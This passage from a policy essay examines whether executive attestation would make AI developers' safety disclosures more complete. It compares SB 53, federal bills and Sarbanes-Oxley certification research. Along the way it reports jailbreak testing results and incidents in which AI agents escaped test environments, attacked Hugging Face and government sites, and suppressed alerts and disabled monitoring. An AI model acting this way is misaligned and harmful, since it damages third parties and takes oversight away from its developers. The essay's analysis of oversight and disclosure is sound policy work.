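The bill does include some personal liability. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully violated the order could face up to ten years in prison. A civil penalty for an executive who signed a false system card would be a modest addition by comparison.

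A verifier might still require an officer's signature. Financial auditors routinely make a company's management confirm in writing that it has given them all the relevant records, and a verifier that must certify that its own report omits nothing material would have an obvious reason to demand something similar. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would write the detailed regulations, could also make this confirmation a minimum requirement for assessments. The Under Secretary could set formats and procedures for developers' reports too, but a court might doubt that this includes the power to make an executive personally answerable for a report's completeness.

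The bill might prevent states from requiring a signature. It would forbid them to impose new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The clause would probably cover a signature requirement, because a rule about who must sign a risk disclosure is plainly a rule about disclosure. A state could make the weaker argument that it may still require a signature from the developer's own officer, because the clause separately mentions attestation only by somebody other than the developer.

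### Where the federal proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law, and its next version may be quite different. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with other AI bills for a vote in December.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly override only less strict state laws, so a state could probably add an officer's attestation. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI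 systems that help build their successors. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress takes over in January 2027 must start again.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The response to a demand for proof would be a natural place to require an officer's signature, because the officer would be answering a specific question. Such a demand would work much like a request under the EU's Article 91, and would also depend on officials asking the right question.

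In September, senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed a bill that deals more directly with public documents. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce it. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. Companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse and dangerous operation. They would have to update these disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

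In an earlier letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The comparison suggests a way to get complete documents without requiring a signature. Nobody at the food company signs a nutrition label, but it is useful because the law fixes its contents and shoppers can compare one box with another. A fixed list could do the same for the parts of a system card that every developer can fill in, such as the results of a standard test, but it would miss whatever its drafters had not foreseen.

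The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act takes a similar approach. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the FTC would set the transparency requirements, and companies would give consumers and the FTC information about training data, training methods and capabilities.

Some lawmakers want to punish executives personally for what their companies do. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily halt some advanced models. Certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was still in committee in November. Such a penalty would give executives a strong reason to avoid the forbidden conduct, but it wouldn't necessarily make their documents more complete. It could also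 make executives more reluctant to write down anything that looked like evidence of recklessness.

Lawsuits could put more pressure on developers to publish complete documents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In American lawsuits each side can usually demand the other's internal records, so a developer that hid a bad result would be more likely to be found out if the model later hurt someone. The records would come out only after the harm, but that prospect might influence what the developer published beforehand.

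The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that, according to the Associated Press, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The committee could keep directors better informed about safety problems, and the auditor could look for facts the company had missed. But the accord has no legal force, doesn't require anyone to attest that a system card is complete, and sets no penalty for a director who allows an omission.

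### Would a stock market listing bring a signature?

The chief executive and chief financial officer of an American company with publicly traded shares must already certify the annual and quarterly reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission. If OpenAI or Anthropic listed its shares in the United States, its executives would have to do the same.

Executives of a publicly traded AI company would have to certify its financial reports but not its system cards, which aren't part of those reports. Being publicly traded doesn't by itself make a company's safety documents complete. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for years, and its executives certify its accounts, but Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro still came late. Meta is also publicly traded, and critics found its report on Llama 4 thin.

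A listing could still have an indirect effect, because investors can compare what a company tells them with what it tells everyone else. Pao and colleagues describe such a case at General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car company. In October 2023, a Cruise vehicle struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, without disclosing the dragging. State and federal rules required Cruise to report what had happened, and the full account became public after California's motor vehicle department suspended its permit.

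Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let their main claims go ahead. The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences enough to support a claim that Cruise knowingly made false statements. The investors had not yet proved anything, but the case shows how confidential reports under laws like the RAISE Act could be used to challenge a system card. It also suggests that a required report can discourage omissions elsewhere, even if no executive signs it.

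Private companies face this risk too, because American securities fraud law also covers privately sold shares. Going public would mainly add many more potential plaintiffs and a market share price, so investors could claim losses when it fell. Cornerstone Research, which Pao and colleagues cite, counted 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up from about 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. The count includes every kind of AI claim and doesn't show how many concerned safety.

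The Cruise case also gives companies a reason to be vague. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court let investors challenge "Level 4 autonomy", because an industry standard defines it, but not "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat in the driver's seat. Pao and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, therefore suggest that AI companies are safer using plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition. An executive who had to sign a system card would probably get the same advice.

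## What has changed since AI safety disclosures became a legal duty?

California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish safety information since 1 January 2026, but it does not require an executive to sign it. Their documents from that year should give some idea of what a legal duty achieves without a signature, but there is little evidence so far that they improved. Several of the year's most important safety facts came to light through an attack on another company, a search of old records and a state investigation. In at least one case, the developer itself was unaware of the facts for months, so a signature would have helped only if the signer had been required to look for them.

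### Length, timing and promises

OpenAI published system cards for two successive coding models, one before the law took effect and one after. The card for GPT-5.2-Codex came out in December 2025, and the last entry in its table of contents is on page 20. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) came out on 5 February and has at least 29 pages. But GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability. That rating activates extra safeguards, which OpenAI describes at length in the card, so the card would probably have grown even without the law.

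Some of the new material is unflattering to OpenAI. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a safeguard on every test request, and found six. Other testers submitted 279 cases in which they thought a safety monitor had failed to block forbidden material, and 132 were real misses. The UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so OpenAI probably did not have to publish this much detail.

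The timing of disclosures is still disputed. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a case from February 2026 in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations for any update that materially increased performance. It told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

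If she is right, readers waited seven days for the card. By 9 April 2025, they had already waited about twice that long for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Two cases can't establish a trend. Still, an executive attesting that every required card had appeared on time would have had to ask which model Deep Think was using, and someone at Google could have told them.

A legal duty can also make a document less substantive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that is less substantive than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This is a predictable response to a law that penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, because promising less lowers the risk of a violation. An officer who had to certify compliance would have the same reason to prefer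 a vague framework.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed one of its thresholds could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, it affects how people interpret test results before anyone is asked to sign for them.

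*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California still faces as it implements the law.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project claimed the model's High cyber rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaching OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also violate the law.

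OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cyber rating alone is enough to require the safeguards.

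Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought that the wording was clear and that OpenAI hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI says in the card that it has no robust test for this ability and relies on rough substitutes.

Outside testing doesn't settle the matter. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But Irregular's *Model Evaluation* supports OpenAI's position, because the model completed none of the test's attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of its reasoning between stages. A model might well be able to keep searching for software bugs for days but not carry out a whole attack.

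The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning the same safeguards after OpenAI's models attacked another company.

An attestation that the card omitted nothing material might not have changed it much, because OpenAI had disclosed the weakness its critics relied on. OpenAI admitted that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this fell short of what its framework would require as proof of adequate safeguards. But the admission comes late in the card, and the introduction states that the High rating activates "the associated safeguards". An officer who had to attest that the card gave a fair overall picture might have moved the admission to the front.

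Certifying compliance with the framework would have been harder, because the officer would have needed to decide before the release what the framework meant. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. The officer might still have chosen OpenAI's reading, and a good-faith exception like the one in SB 53 could have protected that choice if it was reasonable.

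A numerical rule leaves less room for interpretation, but companies can still argue about which models it covers. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

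### What did the companies know when they published?

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into outside organizations during testing. Whether requiring an executive's signature could have led the companies to disclose this sooner depends on who knew about the break-ins and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.3-Codex card | Its internal monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened |
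| February | Anthropic publishes a risk report | The breaches hadn't happened yet |
| April | Earliest breach by a Claude model | Anthropic didn't notice |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the attack | It knew about the attack |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing test transcripts | It didn't yet know what the review would find |
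| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | It had found them in its records |
| August | Anthropic publishes another risk report | It knew about the breaches |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses unexpected activity on U.S. government websites | It had found the activity in a wider review |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew of any breach. Even if the earliest breach happened on April 30, disclosure came 91 days later, and 84 of those days passed before the review began. Any system card Anthropic published in those 84 days left out the breach because the company hadn't found it.

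A duty to inquire might have helped, but asking the testing team would probably not have been enough. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The team could sincerely have told the officer that it was isolated. To find the connection, someone would have had to read the transcripts or check whether the environment could reach outside computers.

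SB 53's rule on incidents does little to encourage that kind of search. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't look (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law also counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic's models stole data from one company and planted malware in another, but these breaches may not have counted.

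What OpenAI knew is less clear. The California Department of Justice alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped from their test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Freedman and Hadfield report that OpenAI says it too had noticed suspicious activity.

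If engineers saw that agents had escaped and didn't tell senior staff, an officer who required signed statements from each team might have learned of it. But if nobody noticed the signs, the teams would have signed in good faith and their statements would not have revealed the escape.

In its February card, OpenAI said that its monitoring covered all internal use of Codex "using standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software for running the model. A careful officer signing the card would have wanted to know how much internal use relied on other software, and whether anyone was monitoring it. We don't know whether asking would have exposed the weaknesses behind the July attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. An officer could have asked for evidence before approving such a claim.

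More incidents emerged once people were looking for them. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the September disclosure concerned websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The state's complaint also mentions attacks on, or unauthorized access to, foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Early in October, OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The February card had disclosed that the monitoring was limited, but not that a model could turn it off.

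### First steps in enforcement

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

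The California Department of Justice says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That number would have been useful in a safety document, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Opening a forbidden web page and attacking another company might both qualify. The state says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

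Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

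The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. For a company of OpenAI's size, that could cost far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. Developers therefore had a reason to avoid misleading safety claims before SB 53, at least if they expected a state to sue.

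If an executive had attested to a claim about constant oversight, Bonta's office could have asked that person what they had checked. But a signature wouldn't have made the company answer a request it was openly refusing.

### How much of the change comes from the law?

The Hugging Face attack explains the timing of Anthropic's transcript review much better than SB 53 does, since the law had been in force for almost seven months by then. A mandatory annual or quarterly search might have found the breaches earlier, but as far as these events show, SB 53 doesn't require one.

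OpenAI's attitude to regulation also changed after the attack. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told the reporter that the extra costs could also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might still be necessary.

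Other rules complicate the comparison. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is a template for developers, and its August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU's code of practice. By November, after SB 53 had passed, METR had added the California law as a source, though the EU code remained the main one. It had also added sections on risk reports for internal use and a log of changes. If a developer's framework improved because it followed such a template, it would be hard to tell whether the California law or the EU code was responsible.

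A better test would compare documents from before and after January 2026, using the same checklist for companies with different duties. SB 53 makes this possible, because its stricter duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose that the large companies' average score on a checklist rose from 11 to 16, and the smaller companies' from 5 to 8. The estimated effect of the additional duties would be:

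(16 − 11) − (8 − 5) = 2 points

Even this estimate would be uncertain, because OpenAI and Anthropic also faced more public pressure than smaller developers after July. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only cards published before the Hugging Face attack, but that would leave less than seven months of documents.

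## Did executive certification improve company accounts after 2002?

California's disclosure law is only about a year old, but American executives have certified their companies' accounts since 2002, and they can go to prison for doing so falsely. One common way of manipulating profits became rarer after 2002, but nobody has shown that the signatures caused this. Companies seem to have switched partly to methods that still let an officer sign truthfully. Most companies that had to correct their accounts had earlier told investors that their financial controls were working.

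### The sworn statements of summer 2002

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* on 27 June 2002. The order applied to 947 companies, all with annual revenue above $1.2 billion. Each company's chief executive and chief financial officer had to swear that, to their knowledge, its latest annual report and later filings were materially accurate and complete. If they couldn't swear to this, they had to explain under oath why it would be incorrect. They also had to say whether they had reviewed their statement with the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

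An officer who knew about a problem could therefore comply without lying. The statements were public, and the SEC made it hard to blur the two options. It supplied the exact wording, and its guidance warned that accidentally leaving even one report off the list might move a statement into the second group.

According to CNN/Money's *SEC's not-so-sweet 16* (2002), 16 of the 691 companies with a 14 August deadline, about 2%, had failed to vouch adequately for their accounts by the SEC's final count. Many of the 16, including WorldCom, Enron and the cable company Adelphia, already had widely known accounting problems.

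So the oath produced very few surprises. Perhaps nearly all the other accounts were sound, but officers whose accounts had hidden problems might also have sworn anyway, or not looked very hard. The SEC expected a response to take about 25 hours on average. That isn't long for checking the accounts of a company with billions in revenue, although officers could rely on work their staff and auditors had already done.

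### Sections 302 and 906

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July 2002, while the first officers were still preparing their sworn statements. From 29 August, an SEC rule under section 302 of the act extended certification to every company that files annual and quarterly reports with the SEC.

Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have reviewed the report. They also certify that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehoods or half-truths and presents the company's finances fairly. An executive who is unaware of an error can therefore sign truthfully.

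The rest of the certificate makes it harder for the officers to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent and detect errors, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. They certify that they have designed these controls so that important information reaches them, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud involving managers or others with an important role in them.

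Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate, in which the officers state that the report complies fully with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. Congress left the words "to my knowledge" out of this certificate, but officers commit a crime only if they know the report falls short when they certify it. An honest mistake is not a crime under section 906, even if it was careless. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer acts willfully.

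### Did investors care about the oath?

Several researchers used share prices to test whether the summer oaths told investors anything. In an event study, the researcher first estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from what happened on the day of interest:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share normally rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but rises 1.7% on such a day, its abnormal return is 0.5%. A positive average abnormal return across many certifying companies would suggest that investors welcomed the oath.

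Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies with the August deadline and found no such effect. Share prices, trading volume and volatility did not change significantly when officers certified or when they missed the deadline. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*. He also said that certification imposed costs without much benefit, but his study could only measure the benefit that investors noticed that summer.

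Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, studied 645 of the same companies and reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how far each share price moved, regardless of direction. If the oath makes one share rise 2% and another fall 2%, the average return is zero, but the average movement is 2%. They compared these movements with those around the same companies' filings from 1995 to 2001, and allowed for profit announcements. Shares moved more than usual around the SEC's order, the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the proposal to extend certification to all companies. They also did so around certifications filed on the deadline, but not around those filed on other days.

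Bhattacharya and colleagues also looked at volatility, so measuring movement in both directions doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Griffin and Lont argue that the other study's benchmark for a normal day included some days when certification might have had an effect, which would make those days look less unusual. They add that it didn't allow for profit announcements, and that most of its "non-certifiers" were simply late. These criticisms are reasonable, but Griffin and Lont's own result for the deadline is fragile, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance once they allow for industry movements.

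It is also unclear what the investors were reacting to. In a letter to the SEC about the study, Griffin wrote that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the rest of the act would cost. If share prices moved because of that uncertainty, the movements reveal little about whether the accounts were accurate.

The clearest positive result comes from banks. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2005) studied 40 large banking companies, all of which certified on time. On the day a bank certified, its shares gained an average of only 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which was not statistically significant. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and banks that had not yet certified rose as well. Hirtle's explanation is that investors concluded from the first two certificates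 that the others would follow. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gives an average of 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

This estimate depends heavily on one day, the day after Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley. Hirtle therefore checked the next 25 largest banks, which were too small to be covered by the SEC's order. Their shares showed no significant reaction, so general news about banking or the act is a less likely explanation.

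Investors may have had more to learn about banks than about other companies, because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans and a bank can quickly change what it holds. The size of the gains was related to several measures of how hard a bank was to assess. Griffin and Lont similarly found a stronger reaction to deadline-day certifications at companies that few analysts followed.

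The difference between banks and other companies can't explain everything, though, because *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) also found positive abnormal returns, on average, among the companies that certified under the order. When an effect is around 1% at most, the choice of companies and dates can determine whether a study finds it.

Even a clear rise in share price would show only that investors believed the accounts more. The oaths mainly covered reports that companies had already published, so they could make readers trust a report without adding any information to it. A share price also reflects only what matters to shareholders, and accounts could become more complete without affecting it if investors had expected the improvement.

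### Honest accounts of manipulated profits

*Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) compares two ways of making profits look better, using the accounts of 8,157 nonfinancial companies from 1987 to 2005.

The first is to change the accounting. A company's profit usually differs from the cash it takes in, because accountants count a sale when the company makes it, even if the customer pays later, and because they have to estimate things like bad debts. The difference is called accruals:

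accruals = profit − cash from operations

Suppose a company reports a profit of 100 and takes in 70 in cash, so its accruals are 30. If companies in its industry with similar sales growth and equipment normally have accruals of 18, the remaining 12 are unexplained and may come from manipulation.

Large unexplained accruals may also have legitimate causes. Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very large ones and found that more than half had big write-downs or restructuring charges, which can be made for good reasons. However, all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals were in the top tenth on this measure in 2000 and 2001, so it does seem to detect real manipulation.

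The second way is to change the business. A company can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward, or produce more goods than it needs so that each one carries a smaller share of the factory's fixed costs. These decisions may harm the company, but the accounts can report them accurately. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of participants said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

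Manipulation through accruals rose in the years before Sarbanes-Oxley, peaked during the scandals and then fell significantly. Most of the fall was in accruals that made profits look higher. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the act and rose after it. Companies that had only just met a target, such as the previous year's profit or the analysts' forecast, had the most obvious motive to manipulate their results, and they also switched from accruals to business decisions.

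A later re-examination makes the switch look less certain. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supports many of the original conclusions, but its attempt to replicate the original results had mixed success, and it found that the trends depend on some choices in the analysis. It also found that companies substituted one method for the other less strongly after the act.

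If companies switched from manipulating accruals to manipulating profits through business decisions, readers of their accounts may have gained less than the fall in accrual manipulation suggests. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that investors seemed slow to recognize the harm from manipulation through business decisions.

An AI developer could make a similar switch by putting less effort into elicitation and accurately reporting the lower score.

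### Weaknesses that companies didn't report

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to report every year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting (the procedures behind the accounts) are effective. At larger companies, the auditor must also give its own opinion. These duties began in November 2004. The worst kind of problem is a "material weakness", which auditors define as one that creates more than a remote likelihood that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a material error (quoted in Ge and McVay, 2005).

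A material weakness, like the nine-day monitoring failure in the invented system card, means the company might not have noticed if something had gone wrong. A reader would want to know that, even though it doesn't prove anything did.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked for unreported weaknesses at companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had withdrawn and corrected published figures. They selected companies whose errors came from weak controls and checked what each had said about its controls while the wrong figures still stood. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses, and that share fell over time.

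Global Compliance News reports that 659 companies in a later, larger study filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement.

It would be a mistake to conclude that only 20% of companies with weak controls reported them. A company that reports a weakness may fix it before it causes an error, and then it never enters the sample. In this invented example, 1,000 companies have a material weakness:

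| | Companies | Later restated |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the weakness | 600 | 60 |
| Didn't report it | 400 | 240 |

Of the 300 companies that restated their accounts, 60 (20%) had reported a weakness, compared with 60% of all the companies. Studies of restatements are good at finding failures of disclosure but much worse at measuring how often disclosure works.

Some of the companies that did not report weaknesses may not have known about them. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies whose managers and auditors had both missed material weaknesses in their first section 404 reviews and later had to amend their reports. But ignorance is probably not the whole explanation. Rice and Weber found that companies with a greater need for outside capital, which had more to lose from worrying investors, were less likely to report weaknesses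 that existed.

### The penalty for speaking up

A company that hides weaknesses in its internal controls should face a greater risk of punishment if its accounts turn out to be wrong, but *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found the opposite. Among companies that restated their accounts, penalties were more likely for those that had reported their weaknesses on time than for those that acknowledged them only after announcing the restatement.

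Rice and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misstatement, according to the American Accounting Association. The evidence for SEC sanctions was similar but weaker. They suggest that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

In the earlier calculation about an AI developer, hiding a bad result cost the company 5 on average, and disclosing it cost 10. Suppose that disclosure also created a record that a court might use against the company, at an expected cost of 4. Disclosure would then cost 14, more than the expected cost of 13 for hiding the result with an officer's signature, so the signature would no longer be enough to make the company disclose.

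A less discouraging possibility is that the companies that reported weaknesses had the most serious ones, and that regulators and investors punished them for the weaknesses rather than for reporting them. Outsiders can't easily tell how serious a weakness was. Either way, a finance chief who saw what happened to other companies would have had little reason to volunteer one.

Rice and colleagues think that the federal ban on misleading statements also covers reports on internal controls, but they acknowledge that these reports involve a good deal of judgement. An officer who called the controls effective can later say that this was an honest opinion, and an AI executive could say the same about a model's safeguards.

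### Executives alone, then executives with auditors

From August 2002 until section 404 took effect in November 2004, officers had to evaluate their company's controls without a separate auditor's opinion on them. Some companies disclosed material weaknesses during this time, and Ge and McVay studied them as a group. So an officer's certification alone can lead companies to disclose some weaknesses, though nobody knows how many stayed hidden.

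Among these studies, only a master's thesis by Sienkiewicz directly compares the two kinds of disclosure, and it is weak evidence. Weaknesses that companies disclosed under section 302 were associated with later restatements caused by error but not fraud, while those disclosed under section 404 were associated with restatements caused by fraud but not error. This makes sense if executives would report problems that might lead to mistakes, but not the control gaps they are using to commit fraud. An outside auditor has no such reason to hide those gaps.

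However, different companies disclosed under the two sections, and auditors may have looked for different kinds of weakness. When Sienkiewicz counted all restatements together, only the section 302 disclosures were associated with them, so the thesis doesn't show that auditors were better at finding problems in general.

Auditors didn't solve the problem either. The companies in Rice and Weber's study that restated their accounts had published the wrong figures while section 404 was in force, and most still hadn't acknowledged their control weaknesses. Another study of control weaknesses, described by the American Accounting Association (2017), led its co-author Professor Ege to say that regulators should have more incentive to penalize companies that don't report them.

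### Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its profits by billions of dollars. He swore the SEC's oath in August 2002, about seven months before the fraud became public. Prosecutors later charged him with certifying false accounts, among many other crimes, and he became the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley. Five former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden the fraud from him. In June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on every count.

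The certificate ruled out the defence that somebody else was responsible for the accounts, but it did not affect the defence he used. The prosecution still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what he had known, much as in an ordinary fraud trial.

Scrushy's acquittal alone doesn't prove that the threat of prison fails to deter executives. Jurors may have distrusted witnesses who hoped for shorter sentences. Scrushy also lost a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, and in 2009 a judge ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. That judgment would worry an executive deciding whether to sign, and it suggests that a civil penalty may be a more practical threat than a long prison sentence when the main dispute is about what an executive knew.

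### Was it the signature?

Besides requiring signatures, Sarbanes-Oxley created a new body to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, protected whistle-blowers and lengthened sentences for fraud. Around the same time, Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed, and television showed executives being arrested. Any of this could have made a finance chief more careful. Cohen and colleagues say they can't tell from their analysis whether the act or these other events caused the fall in accrual manipulation.

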